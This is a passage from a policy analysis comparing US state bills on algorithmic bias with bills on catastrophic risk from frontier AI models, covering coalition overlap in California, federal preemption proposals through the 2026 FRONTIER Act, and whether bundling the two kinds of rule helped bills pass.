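| Supporters, 2024 | 39 | 13 | 1 | 51 | 2% |
| Supporters, 2025 | 54 | 57 | 7 | 104 | 7% |
| Opponents, 2024 | 19 | 26 | 1 | 44 | 2% |
| Opponents, 2025 | 5 | 66 | 5 | 66 | 8% |
| Opponents, 2024, including "oppose unless amended" | 21 | 26 | 2 | 45 | 4% |
| Opponents, 2025, including "oppose unless amended" | 9 | 66 | 8 | 67 | 12% |

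Economic Security California Action was the only group that supported both a bias bill and a catastrophe bill in 2024. In 2025, SEIU California, TechEquity Action, the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy and Tech Oversight joined it in supporting both kinds of bill.

Even bills on the same subject shared few supporters from one year to the next. Ten organisations backed both of the catastrophe bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, which is 12 percent of those that backed either. Eight of the 62 organisations that backed either of the bias bills, AB 2930 and AB 1018, backed both, or 13 percent. The 7 percent overlap between the two subjects in 2025 was a little over half as large.

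The rise since 2024 may also be smaller than it looks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 2930 for an April 2024 hearing lists SEIU California and Oakland Privacy as "support if amended". Neither is on the July list. If we use the April list and count conditional supporters of both 2024 bills, three of 57 organisations (5 percent) backed both.

Eight of the nine opponents of SB 53 in 2025, including the conditional ones, also opposed AB 1018. The ninth was the Insights Association, which represents market researchers. The overlap between the two lists of opponents was only 12 percent because AB 1018 had 66 opponents. Even if all nine had opposed both bills, it would have been just 14 percent. The overlap between the lists of supporters was 7 percent, though it could have been as high as 95 percent.

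The low figure for opponents in 2024 depends on the choice of date. AB 2930's July list leaves out the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and several other trade groups that had opposed the bill in April. That same month, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) listed nine opponents of the frontier bill, eight of whom were also on AB 2930's April list. It is unclear why the trade groups were missing by July, but some may have been among the "various organizations" that, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, had asked for amendments to narrow AB 2930. The committee did not name most of these organizations.

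Four business lobbying groups each opposed all four bills, and therefore both kinds of rule, at some stage: CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. The first three opposed the final version of SB 53 only conditionally. The bias bills also drew dozens of other opponents who took no position on frontier models.

### People and positions missing from the lists

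A list of registered positions gives a three-person start-up the same weight as a union with hundreds of thousands of members. It also leaves out individuals, some of whom mattered more in the fight over SB 1047 than most of the organisations. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Senator Wiener's office publicised their support. Three members of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area, Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, opposed it, according to KQED. Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Newsom had more reason to listen to senior members of his own party than to some of the organisations on the June list, such as the Flasher Barricade Association.

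Positions also change after a committee prints its analysis. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024, two months after the June list. In the letter, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), OpenAI asked for federal policies in place of "a patchwork of state laws". In 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53, because Wiener's last amendments had appeared only the week before.

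The lack of a registered position is harder to interpret than support or opposition. Anthropic registered support for SB 53 but no position on AB 1018. It may have had no view on AB 1018, not wanted to annoy customers who would have had to comply, or had too few lobbyists to follow both bills.

### Organisations that backed both kinds of bill

Economic Security California Action is the only organisation on all four lists of unconditional supporters, and it co-sponsored both frontier bills. Its parent group, the Economic Security Project, campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against corporate concentration. The group had a reason to like SB 1047 that had little to do with catastrophe or discrimination in decisions. Besides the safety duties, the bill's spring version proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and would have stopped cloud companies and frontier developers from charging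 anticompetitive prices. An organisation may support two bills for different reasons, so supporting both doesn't show that it wanted a single law.

SEIU California and TechEquity Action, the sponsors of AB 1018, both supported SB 53. Of SB 53's three sponsors, only Economic Security California Action registered support for AB 1018; Encode and the Secure AI Project did not.

Encode's absence is surprising, because it began with a campaign about biased software. Sneha Revanur founded it as a high-school student in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores. By 2024 it was co-sponsoring SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a letter from Encode that covers testing, cybersecurity and the monitoring of very large models, but not discrimination. Encode also promised that the bill would not burden the "broader business and academic community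 using AI tools". Wiener also argued that companies building applications on top of AI models would have no new duties.

This was a good argument for a frontier bill, but a chapter on bias would have made it false, because a law like AB 2930 regulates the same businesses that Encode and Wiener were reassuring. Neither appears to have objected to bias rules as such, and Wiener seems to have been handling AB 1018 on the Senate floor. According to BillTrack50, the Senate moved that bill to the inactive file at his request on September 13, 2025, the day after Bauer-Kahan announced her pause. A member of the Assembly can't make motions in the Senate and needs a friendly senator to make them for her, so the request doesn't suggest that Wiener was sabotaging a competitor to his own bill.

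When Workday, a company that sells personnel software, supported AB 2930 in April 2024, it gave a practical argument against combining bias rules with catastrophe rules. It said that attempts to deal with every AI issue in a single measure too often "collapse under their own weight", and it praised AB 2930 for concentrating on algorithmic discrimination. Workday also had a commercial interest, since it had been promoting its own model bill on automated decisions in several states and wouldn't have wanted a fight over bioweapons to delay it.

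The University of California supported SB 53, which would put CalCompute on its premises if possible, and opposed AB 1018, which would have covered software in its hospitals. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports that the university's health system expected AB 1018 to cost it $42 million at first and about $24 million in ongoing expenses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took similar positions in 2024, when it opposed AB 2930 and would have supported SB 1047 with amendments.

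### Why most civil-rights groups stayed out of the frontier debate

Equal Rights Advocates, the Greenlining Institute and the San Francisco branch of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights registered support for AB 1018 and took no position on SB 53. No supporter of AB 1018 was on SB 53's list of opponents.

The committee analyses do not record why these groups stayed out. Most likely, they stayed out because they had limited staff and their own bill to pass against 66 opponents. Their clients were also already dealing with automated decisions about rent, loans and jobs. AB 1018's sponsors pointed out in their letter that such systems were in use long before large language models.

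Some AI ethics researchers, who study bias and other present harms, have a stronger objection to the focus on catastrophe. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on large models in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a public statement that talk of hypothetical dangers distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. If they are right, a frontier law could make bias rules harder to pass even if it is a separate bill, because a governor who signs it can claim to have dealt with AI.

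Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed some people headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. These readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments can't rule out distraction in a state capitol, though, because a legislature has a fixed number of hearing days and a governor may want to sign only so many AI bills that industry dislikes.

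There is a similar separation between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers in either field from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, and removing a small number of the best-connected authors from the network made the separation much sharper.

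The supporters' lists show roughly the same pattern, with a handful of organisations connecting two large groups. The comparison with research co-authorship is limited, because researchers who study different problems seldom write papers together even when they get on well, while campaigners need much less in common to sign the same letter. But the connecting organisations, such as Economic Security California Action, may be important despite being few, since the two groups would have little regular contact without them.

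### Why Anthropic and the trade groups disagreed

CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association sent a joint letter on SB 53 in 2025, and Anthropic sent its own. Both sides said they wanted AI to be safe but disagreed about the bill's cost and whom it should cover.

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise the existing practices of frontier developers, including its own. It already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. Its main worry was that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety programmes to keep up with rivals. A disclosure law costs such a company little and prevents competitors from saving money by disclosing less. SB 1047 had been a harder choice. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill, then told Newsom in August 2024 that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing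 it. In its SB 53 letter, Anthropic criticised the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates".

The trade groups raised several objections to SB 53:

- A developer should not be responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified.
- Summaries of risks from in-house models could fall into the hands of criminals or foreign governments once the state held them.
- The whistleblower rules created a special standard for one industry, with vague terms like "specific and substantial danger".
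- A $1 million penalty was too high for a paperwork error, and companies should have at least sixty days to fix a violation.

The trade groups also argued that SB 53 covered too few companies. Its revenue threshold exempts small companies from the full duties, and the groups pointed out that small companies can build dangerous models too. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek and a warning from Newsom's expert group against thresholds based on developer size. Anthropic praised the threshold because it spared smaller companies that were unlikely to build powerful models.

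The trade groups' point about DeepSeek was reasonable. But a year earlier, CalChamber's coalition had opposed SB 1047 partly because of its effect on start-ups. Removing the revenue threshold from SB 53 would have placed more duties on young companies and probably given the bill more opponents. It is hard to know how much the coalition wanted the change itself rather than a reason to object.

Anthropic and the trade associations probably disagreed more because of whom they represent than because of any single argument. Anthropic only has to judge whether a law helps or hurts one company. A trade association also represents members that build products on other companies' models, or that don't want states to get used to regulating software. A frontier law gives those members no competitive advantage and sets a precedent they don't want. The same reasoning fits Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic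 endorsed even though it requires yearly audits. A large developer that already uses outside testers would have to pay for an audit, but so would its main rivals.

Both sides preferred federal rules. In a statement on SB 1047, CalChamber (2024) argued that the federal government was already dealing with frontier safety. Anthropic said in 2025 that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but that AI would advance before Washington reached a consensus. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but later moved towards Anthropic's position, supporting New York's RAISE Act in its amended form.

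### What businesses wanted from bias bills

Businesses were also divided over bias bills, at least at first. Microsoft and Workday registered support for AB 2930 in April 2024, and the software trade association BSA would have supported it if it were amended. Companies like these sell tools to cautious employers. Workday wrote that legislation was needed to close an "AI trust gap", and a recognised standard would have given its customers a reason to feel safe buying. Microsoft said the bill matched its own framework for responsible AI, much as Anthropic later said of SB 53.

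By July, neither company was still listed as a supporter. Bauer-Kahan had by then amended the bill to ban developers from selling tools that discriminate and to let the state's Civil Rights Department sue developers, which may have made it less attractive to sellers. By 2025, BSA opposed AB 1018 outright.

Google objected to AB 2930's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered tools that "contributed to" unjustified differences in treatment. It wanted the bill to cover only tools that resulted in unlawful differences, arguing that California would otherwise hold software to a stricter discrimination standard than people. That May, Colorado's legislators had narrowed their own definition in a similar way.

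The companies that use the software mostly said existing law was enough. Credit unions and other lenders pointed out that two federal laws already require them to tell rejected applicants why and let them dispute the data. They also said a right of appeal would bring back a kind of manual review that mortgage lenders had hardly used for almost thirty years. Hospitals and insurers asked for exemptions on similar grounds.

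CalChamber's coalition objected to AB 1018's compulsory audits for a different reason. It said there were so few qualified auditors that a mandate would let them charge whatever they liked. In July 2025 Bauer-Kahan agreed to postpone audits of developers until 2030, drop them for companies that only use the software, and remove the right to opt out of automated decisions. These concessions did not win over the coalition.

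CalChamber's positions on the two kinds of bill are hard to reconcile. It criticised SB 1047 for regulating AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". But it also opposed AB 2930, which did regulate high-risk applications, because it held that discrimination is the same problem whether a person or a program causes it.

Bias bills also lost some expected allies. The ACLU's California lobbying arm and EFF both opposed AB 2930. EFF thought a single set of standards could not work for decisions as different as those on jobs, housing and public services. In April 2024, SEIU California, TechEquity and Oakland Privacy withheld full support and asked for independent auditors and a looser test for how much the software had to influence a decision. They also wanted the bill to leave out the management of existing employees, because software can harm workers in ways unrelated to discrimination.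 Bauer-Kahan accepted the looser test. Four months later, she limited the bill to employment to try to save it.

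## Federal preemption: one measure aimed at both

CalChamber, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about particular state bills, but all three said they preferred federal rules. Since 2025, members of Congress and President Trump have tried several times to displace state AI laws. The first attempt would have stopped states from enforcing either bias rules or catastrophe rules, which gave supporters of each a reason to defend the other. Later proposals separated the two again.

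Congress can preempt state law by setting a floor and letting states go further, by setting a ceiling that no state may exceed, or by forbidding state rules without writing any federal ones. The Clean Air Act set a floor, and the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, recommends it as a model.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category covered software whose scores, classifications or recommendations materially influence or replace human decisions.

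The supermarket's ranking tool fits that definition, so Colorado could not have made the chain write an impact assessment before 2035. California could not have enforced a law like SB 53 either, because such a law regulates AI models and requires documents about them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, warned that the House and Senate versions would both curb frontier bills such as SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and could have sweeping effects on the regulation of algorithms in general. Laws that treat software like anything else would have survived, so a rejected applicant could still have sued for discrimination under ordinary employment law.

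Supporters of bias rules stood to lose a law that Colorado had already enacted, while supporters of frontier rules were mostly defending bills. After the moratorium's defeat, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Michigan's AI Transparency Act as the three most significant of those bills.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. The exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child-safety advocates objected that this condition would defeat the exemption's purpose. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

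The compromise was an early test of whether the opposition would stay united. Its exemption was meant to satisfy children's groups and musicians, and it offered nothing to supporters of bias or frontier rules. The children's groups and musicians still opposed the measure, perhaps out of loyalty to the others, though the weakness of the exemption is enough to explain their opposition.

### Who signed the letters

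Before the Senate vote, Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, coordinated one of several joint letters, which 141 organisations signed. The signatories included the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group; the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company; and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology. They warned that a company could escape accountability even if it deliberately designed an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm. Such an algorithm could be a biased hiring tool or a model that helps someone build a weapon.

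Forty attorneys general from both parties, including those of Colorado, California and New York, wrote to Congress asking it to reject the moratorium. They listed rules on deepfakes, spam calls and rent-setting software among the laws it threatened. A group of 260 state legislators, with at least one from every state, sent a separate letter. When House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill that November, 36 attorneys general wrote again, and the bill passed without the provision.

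These letters united people who wanted very different laws, but signing one committed them to little. A Republican attorney general who cared about deepfakes could defend a state's right to regulate AI without supporting either Colorado's act or SB 53. Though the letters are good evidence that the signers opposed federal preemption, they do little to show that the signers agreed on which AI laws states should pass.

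### The order of December 2025

Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In December 2025 he signed an executive order on the subject. A draft that leaked in November criticised both California's frontier law and Colorado's bias law. The final order named only Colorado's, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results".

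Suppose a supermarket's hiring tool predicts how long applicants will stay in the job and ranks mothers lower as a result. On Trump's theory, a company that adjusts the ranking to avoid a disparate impact is replacing a true output with a false one. But a ranking is partly a judgement about what the employer should value. Colorado's 2024 act required reasonable care against discrimination that was already unlawful, and it did not prescribe any particular ranking.

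An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so neither Colorado's act nor SB 53 fell. The order instead told federal agencies to put pressure on the states by several routes:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list burdensome state laws, and states with such laws could lose some broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
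- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national standard for disclosures about AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The trade commission's task targeted laws like Colorado's, and the communications commission's task targeted laws like SB 53. The order therefore threatened both bias rules and catastrophe rules, but with different legal arguments, so a court could accept one and reject the other. The Justice Department tested the argument about bias first, when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April 2026. Colorado's replacement law then dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, the part Trump had attacked.

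The order also called for a bill that would preempt state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. It included no such exemption for laws on discrimination or catastrophic risk.

### The Great American AI Act

The White House became more interested in frontier safety after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that combined preemption with federal frontier rules. Trahan cited Mythos as a reason for supporting the bill, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI.

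Section 121 of the House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before deployment, such as training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have enforced generally applicable laws and laws on activities "upon or after" deployment.

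SB 53's frontier framework clearly falls within this ban, because it describes how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it. It is less clear whether the ban covers the duty to report incidents, since many incidents happen after release. Trahan's office evidently meant to replace the whole law, since its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

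Colorado's 2026 law looks much safer from preemption because the supermarket chain's main duties, such as notice and human review, arise after deployment, when it uses the tool on an applicant. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* likewise concludes that states would largely have kept their authority over how people use AI.

Bullock disagrees and thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted Colorado's law. He expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A state law on the use of AI could similarly regulate developers in effect if they could comply only by retraining their models.

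This argument is stronger for some bias rules than for others. A chain can tell applicants about its software without anyone changing the model. But if a state banned the sale of any hiring tool with a discriminatory effect, the developer might have to retrain the tool, and a court could call that a rule on development. The draft had no size threshold to prevent this. Its definition of an AI model covered any set of weights learned from data, and a chain that fine-tuned the tool on its own records would have become a developer itself.

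The draft's distinction between developing and deploying a system could have split a single sentence of Texas's HB 149. Under the draft's wording, the ban on developing a system with the intent to discriminate would probably have lapsed for three years, while the ban on deploying one would have remained.

### What the draft offered in return

Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced the state frontier laws with federal rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's frontier provisions closely tracked those of California, New York and Illinois. The draft went further than any of them on audits. Illinois's auditors check only compliance, but under the draft a licensed auditor would also have judged whether the company's framework was good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. Large developers could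 have owed $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, for each day of a violation.

Bullock saw two gaps in these rules. The draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. It also protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, so an engineer who warned the government about a dangerous but lawful project would have had no federal protection.

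State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the audit reports and sue developers. Trahan's office compared this shared enforcement to the Clean Air Act. The comparison works for enforcement but not for the level of protection, because no state could have set a stricter standard for model development, as the Center for American Progress wanted. The audit rules would also have expired after three years, on the same day as the preemption.

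The draft contained no equivalent exchange for bias rules. If it did displace part of Colorado's law, applicants there would not have gained a federal right to an explanation in return.

### Frontier safety groups turned down the first offer

The draft offered AI safety groups much of what they had sought in the states, but several rejected it. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026), the group described the laws at risk as ones that protect children, workers and consumers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but told Roll Call that this did not justify preemption and that states were doing far more on child safety and consumer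 protection.

Other opponents emphasized civil rights. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the draft traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

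AI safety groups had their own reasons to refuse. Bullock called the draft the best federal frontier framework yet, but thought it would do more harm than good as written, largely because it would block stricter state laws on AI development over the next three years. He also thought it was bad politics to threaten child-safety laws that have strong supporters for the sake of a frontier-model bill. But he predicted that most of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly displaced only the three state frontier laws.

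### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan tried roughly that when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, after seven weeks of consultation. The bill was referred to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It keeps the published frameworks, incident reports and licensed auditors, and puts a new under secretary of commerce in charge. The under secretary could adjust the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations by rule (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

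Trahan's office says in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* that the new preemption clause covers only the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and leaves states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection. By that description, the clause would preempt SB 53's main duties but not Colorado's law.

| Measure | Colorado's bias law at the time | California's SB 53 |
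|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years, if enacted |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Stays in force, but named as a target | Stays in force, but a federal disclosure standard could override it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Probably survives, though Bullock disagrees | Mostly suspended for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Survives | Main duties displaced, with no end date |

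The opposition then split. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far, endorsed the new bill. *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions released by Trahan's office, includes praise from several organisations that work on frontier safety. Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, called the new bill "very much a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained. Encode was willing to work on the bill even though it would displace much of the state law Encode had helped to pass.

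Americans for Responsible Innovation withheld its support. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that the preemption had no expiry date and would take effect immediately, although the market for auditors would take years to develop. He also feared that loose drafting could extend the preemption to laws on harm to patients and consumers. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, shared his concern about timing.

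Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who helped remove the 2025 moratorium, has since proposed her own frontier framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a review for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that any federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute". Congress could preempt state laws on frontier models alone, as the FRONTIER Act does, or on AI in general, which would put Colorado's law at risk again.

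### A coalition against broad preemption

The groups split when offered federal frontier rules with narrow preemption, but the split was not between those focused on bias and those focused on catastrophe. A consumer group switched to supporting the bill, while one of the best-known AI safety campaigns kept objecting. Trahan's collection includes no quotes from civil-rights groups or unions. They may have opposed the bill, but they also had less reason to take a position once it no longer threatened their laws, just as most of them had stayed out of the debate on SB 53.

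The AI safety groups that welcomed the FRONTIER Act did not give up bias rules to get it, because the sponsors had already protected those rules from preemption. A harder test of whether these groups would defend bias rules would be a bill that imposed strong frontier duties and left state frontier laws alone but abolished state bias laws. Nobody has proposed one. The June draft came closest, but it also threatened the safety groups' own state laws, so we can't tell from their refusal whether they would reject a bill for the sake of civil-rights groups alone.

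Americans for Responsible Innovation has published the terms on which it would accept federal preemption. Congress would have to enact a strong federal framework, and it could preempt state law only on the specific frontier functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk. Other state laws, and people's right to sue under them, would have to stay. These terms would protect Colorado's bias law, but they would also remove the common threat that brought its supporters together with supporters of SB 53.

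## Did joining the two help or hurt?

A governor's signature is a poor measure of whether a rule succeeded. Governor Polis signed Colorado's 2024 act, but no company ever had to write the impact assessments it required. In July 2026, two months after the legislature replaced the act, the commercial website AI Law Tracker still listed it as "Enacted", with a start date of January 2027.

### Four steps of survival

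A better measure has four steps:

1. Both chambers pass the rule.
2. The governor signs it or lets it become law.
3. It comes into force, so companies have to comply.
4. It keeps the main duties its sponsors proposed.

The two halves of a joint act can take effect at different times. The first AI provisions of Connecticut's 2026 act took effect on October 1, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026). Protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers began that month, but employers have another year before they must tell applicants about hiring software.

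The fourth step measures what a rule lost, not how strong it is. Illinois's House Bill 3773 had few duties to begin with, which is partly why it kept them.

The table shows the results of the four steps for twenty bills, as of early December 2026. It includes every bill described above that joined a bias rule to a catastrophe rule or a general safety rule, even briefly. It also includes the separate bills that passed at least one chamber, but leaves out laws for government agencies or a single industry. "Separate" means there is no good evidence that the bill's fate depended on a rule of the other kind.

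| Bill | Form of bundling | Bias rule | Catastrophe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont H.711 (2024) and H.341 (2025) | Common duty | Died in committee | Died in committee |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | Common duty in the first draft | Passed the Senate only | General safety rule, cut in committee |
| Virginia HB 747 (2024) | Common duty in the first draft | Postponed in committee | General safety rule, cut in committee |
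| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Omnibus act | Signed; notices start in October 2027; right to reasons lost | In force; duty to remove dangers lost |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Separate | – | Passed, then vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Separate | – | In force; framework and reports kept, audits lost |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Separate | – | Signed; starts in January 2027; ban on dangerous releases lost |
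| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Separate | – | Signed; starts in January 2027; main duties kept, including audits |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Separate when passed | Signed, then replaced before its main duties began | – |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Separate | Signed; starts in January 2027; no duty of care or impact assessment | – |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | Separate | Passed the Senate only, after heavy cuts | – |
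| California AB 2930 (2024) | Separate | Passed the Assembly only | – |
| California AB 1018 (2025–26) | Separate | Passed the Assembly only; testing and audits lost | – |
| California SB 7 (2025) | Separate | Passed, then vetoed | – |
| California SB 947 (2026) | Separate | Signed; starts in July 2027; main duties kept | – |
| New York AI Act (2025–26) | Separate | Passed the Senate twice, never the Assembly | – |
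| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Separate | Passed, then vetoed | – |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Separate | In force; duty of care and impact assessment lost | – |
| Illinois HB 3773 (2024) | Separate | In force; main duties kept | – |

### Pooled votes

The main argument for joining bias and catastrophe rules is that a joint bill could combine their supporters. The argument holds only if the two kinds of rules have different supporters, each group would accept the other's rules to get its own, and at least one kind lacks the votes to pass alone.

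California's lists of supporters support the premise that different people back the two kinds of bill, since only 7 percent of the organisations that backed either bill in 2025 backed both. Frontier bills may also need more public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the subject is closer to people's own lives, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships or mental health. A frontier bill's sponsor might therefore want to add a subject of that kind. But none of those three subjects is discrimination, so this evidence supports adding rules on chatbots or layoffs more than adding a bias rule.

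Nobody has tested whether the two camps would accept each other's rules. No legislator in any of these states is on record as voting for one kind of rule to get the other.

The premise about missing votes is the weakest. Illinois's frontier bill passed the House 110 to 0, and New York's chapter amendment passed the Senate 58 to 1. Even SB 1047, the most contested frontier bill to pass, won three-quarters of the votes cast in each chamber before Governor Newsom vetoed it. Governors also stopped several bias bills that had enough votes, by vetoing them, as in Virginia, or threatening to, as in Connecticut. Virginia's HB 2094 passed the House 52 to 46, so a few more votes would not have reached the two-thirds needed to override Governor Youngkin's veto.

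The argument is stronger for bills that never got a floor vote. Adding the New York AI Act to the RAISE Act might have helped the bias rules in the Assembly, but it would have put the frontier-model rules at some risk.

Sponsors can also gain allies by narrowing a bill. In 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed AB 2930, which was much broader than SB 947, a bill that deals only with firing and discipline. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) counts SB 947 among the foundation's wins and credits its labour partners. McNerney got that support without adding a frontier rule.

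### Pooled opposition

The opposite argument is that a joint bill faces the opponents of both sets of rules. Bias rules apply to every employer, lender and hospital that uses the covered software. Many of them oppose such rules and will fight any bill that contains them, so a catastrophe rule could fail because of a dispute about hiring tools.

Almost all the harm from joining the two would fall on the frontier rules. In 2025, nine organisations opposed SB 53 at least conditionally, 66 opposed AB 1018, and eight were on both lists. If Wiener and Bauer-Kahan had merged the bills and every opponent had kept its position, the bias rules would have gained one new opponent and the frontier rules 58.

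National figures also suggest that bias bills are harder to pass. Gluck and colleagues found that five of the 2025 bills on high-risk or automated decisions passed their first chamber, while 19 never moved past introduction. Among bills that regulated industry, 24 percent of those on particular technologies were enacted, compared with 15 percent of those on particular uses. The comparison is rough, because the bills on particular technologies include many about chatbots and labels on AI-generated content. Gluck and colleagues also counted a bill as enacted once the legislature passed it, so their figures include SB 7, which Newsom later vetoed.

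Connecticut's 2026 act shows that opposition to a bias rule doesn't have to defeat a frontier rule in the same act. Business groups, hospitals and restaurants objected to its employment rules, but it still passed the House 131 to 17. Before it passed, Maroney had weakened those rules and added others that the governor wanted. A sponsor can therefore overcome opposition by making concessions, but those concessions can weaken the law.

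Business opposition can also fail to stop a separate bias bill. WilmerHale reports that the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947 and that CalChamber led the campaign against it, complaining of "overly broad definitions". Newsom signed it anyway. A joint bill with strong union support might pass despite the same opposition.

On balance, this is a good reason for supporters of a popular frontier bill to keep it separate, since they have little to gain from adding a bias chapter and could attract dozens of opponents. It gives supporters of a bias bill much less reason to avoid a frontier chapter, because most organised opponents of frontier rules already oppose their bill.

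### Dilution

Another worry is that joint acts pass only when both halves are weak. The sponsor of a joint bill needs the consent of more groups and usually has to make cuts to get it. Each group asks for cuts to the half that affects it, so both halves get weaker.

Connecticut's act fits this description. Its bias provisions require less than the separate law Colorado passed the same spring, and its frontier AI provisions require less than Illinois's law.

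However, the table shows that separate bills lost important duties too. The bias rules in Colorado, Texas and AB 1018 shrank even with no frontier rule to bargain over, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act shrank although neither contained a bias rule. Gluck and colleagues describe a general shift in 2025 from impact assessments to disclosure. They also note that the California and New York frontier bills left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

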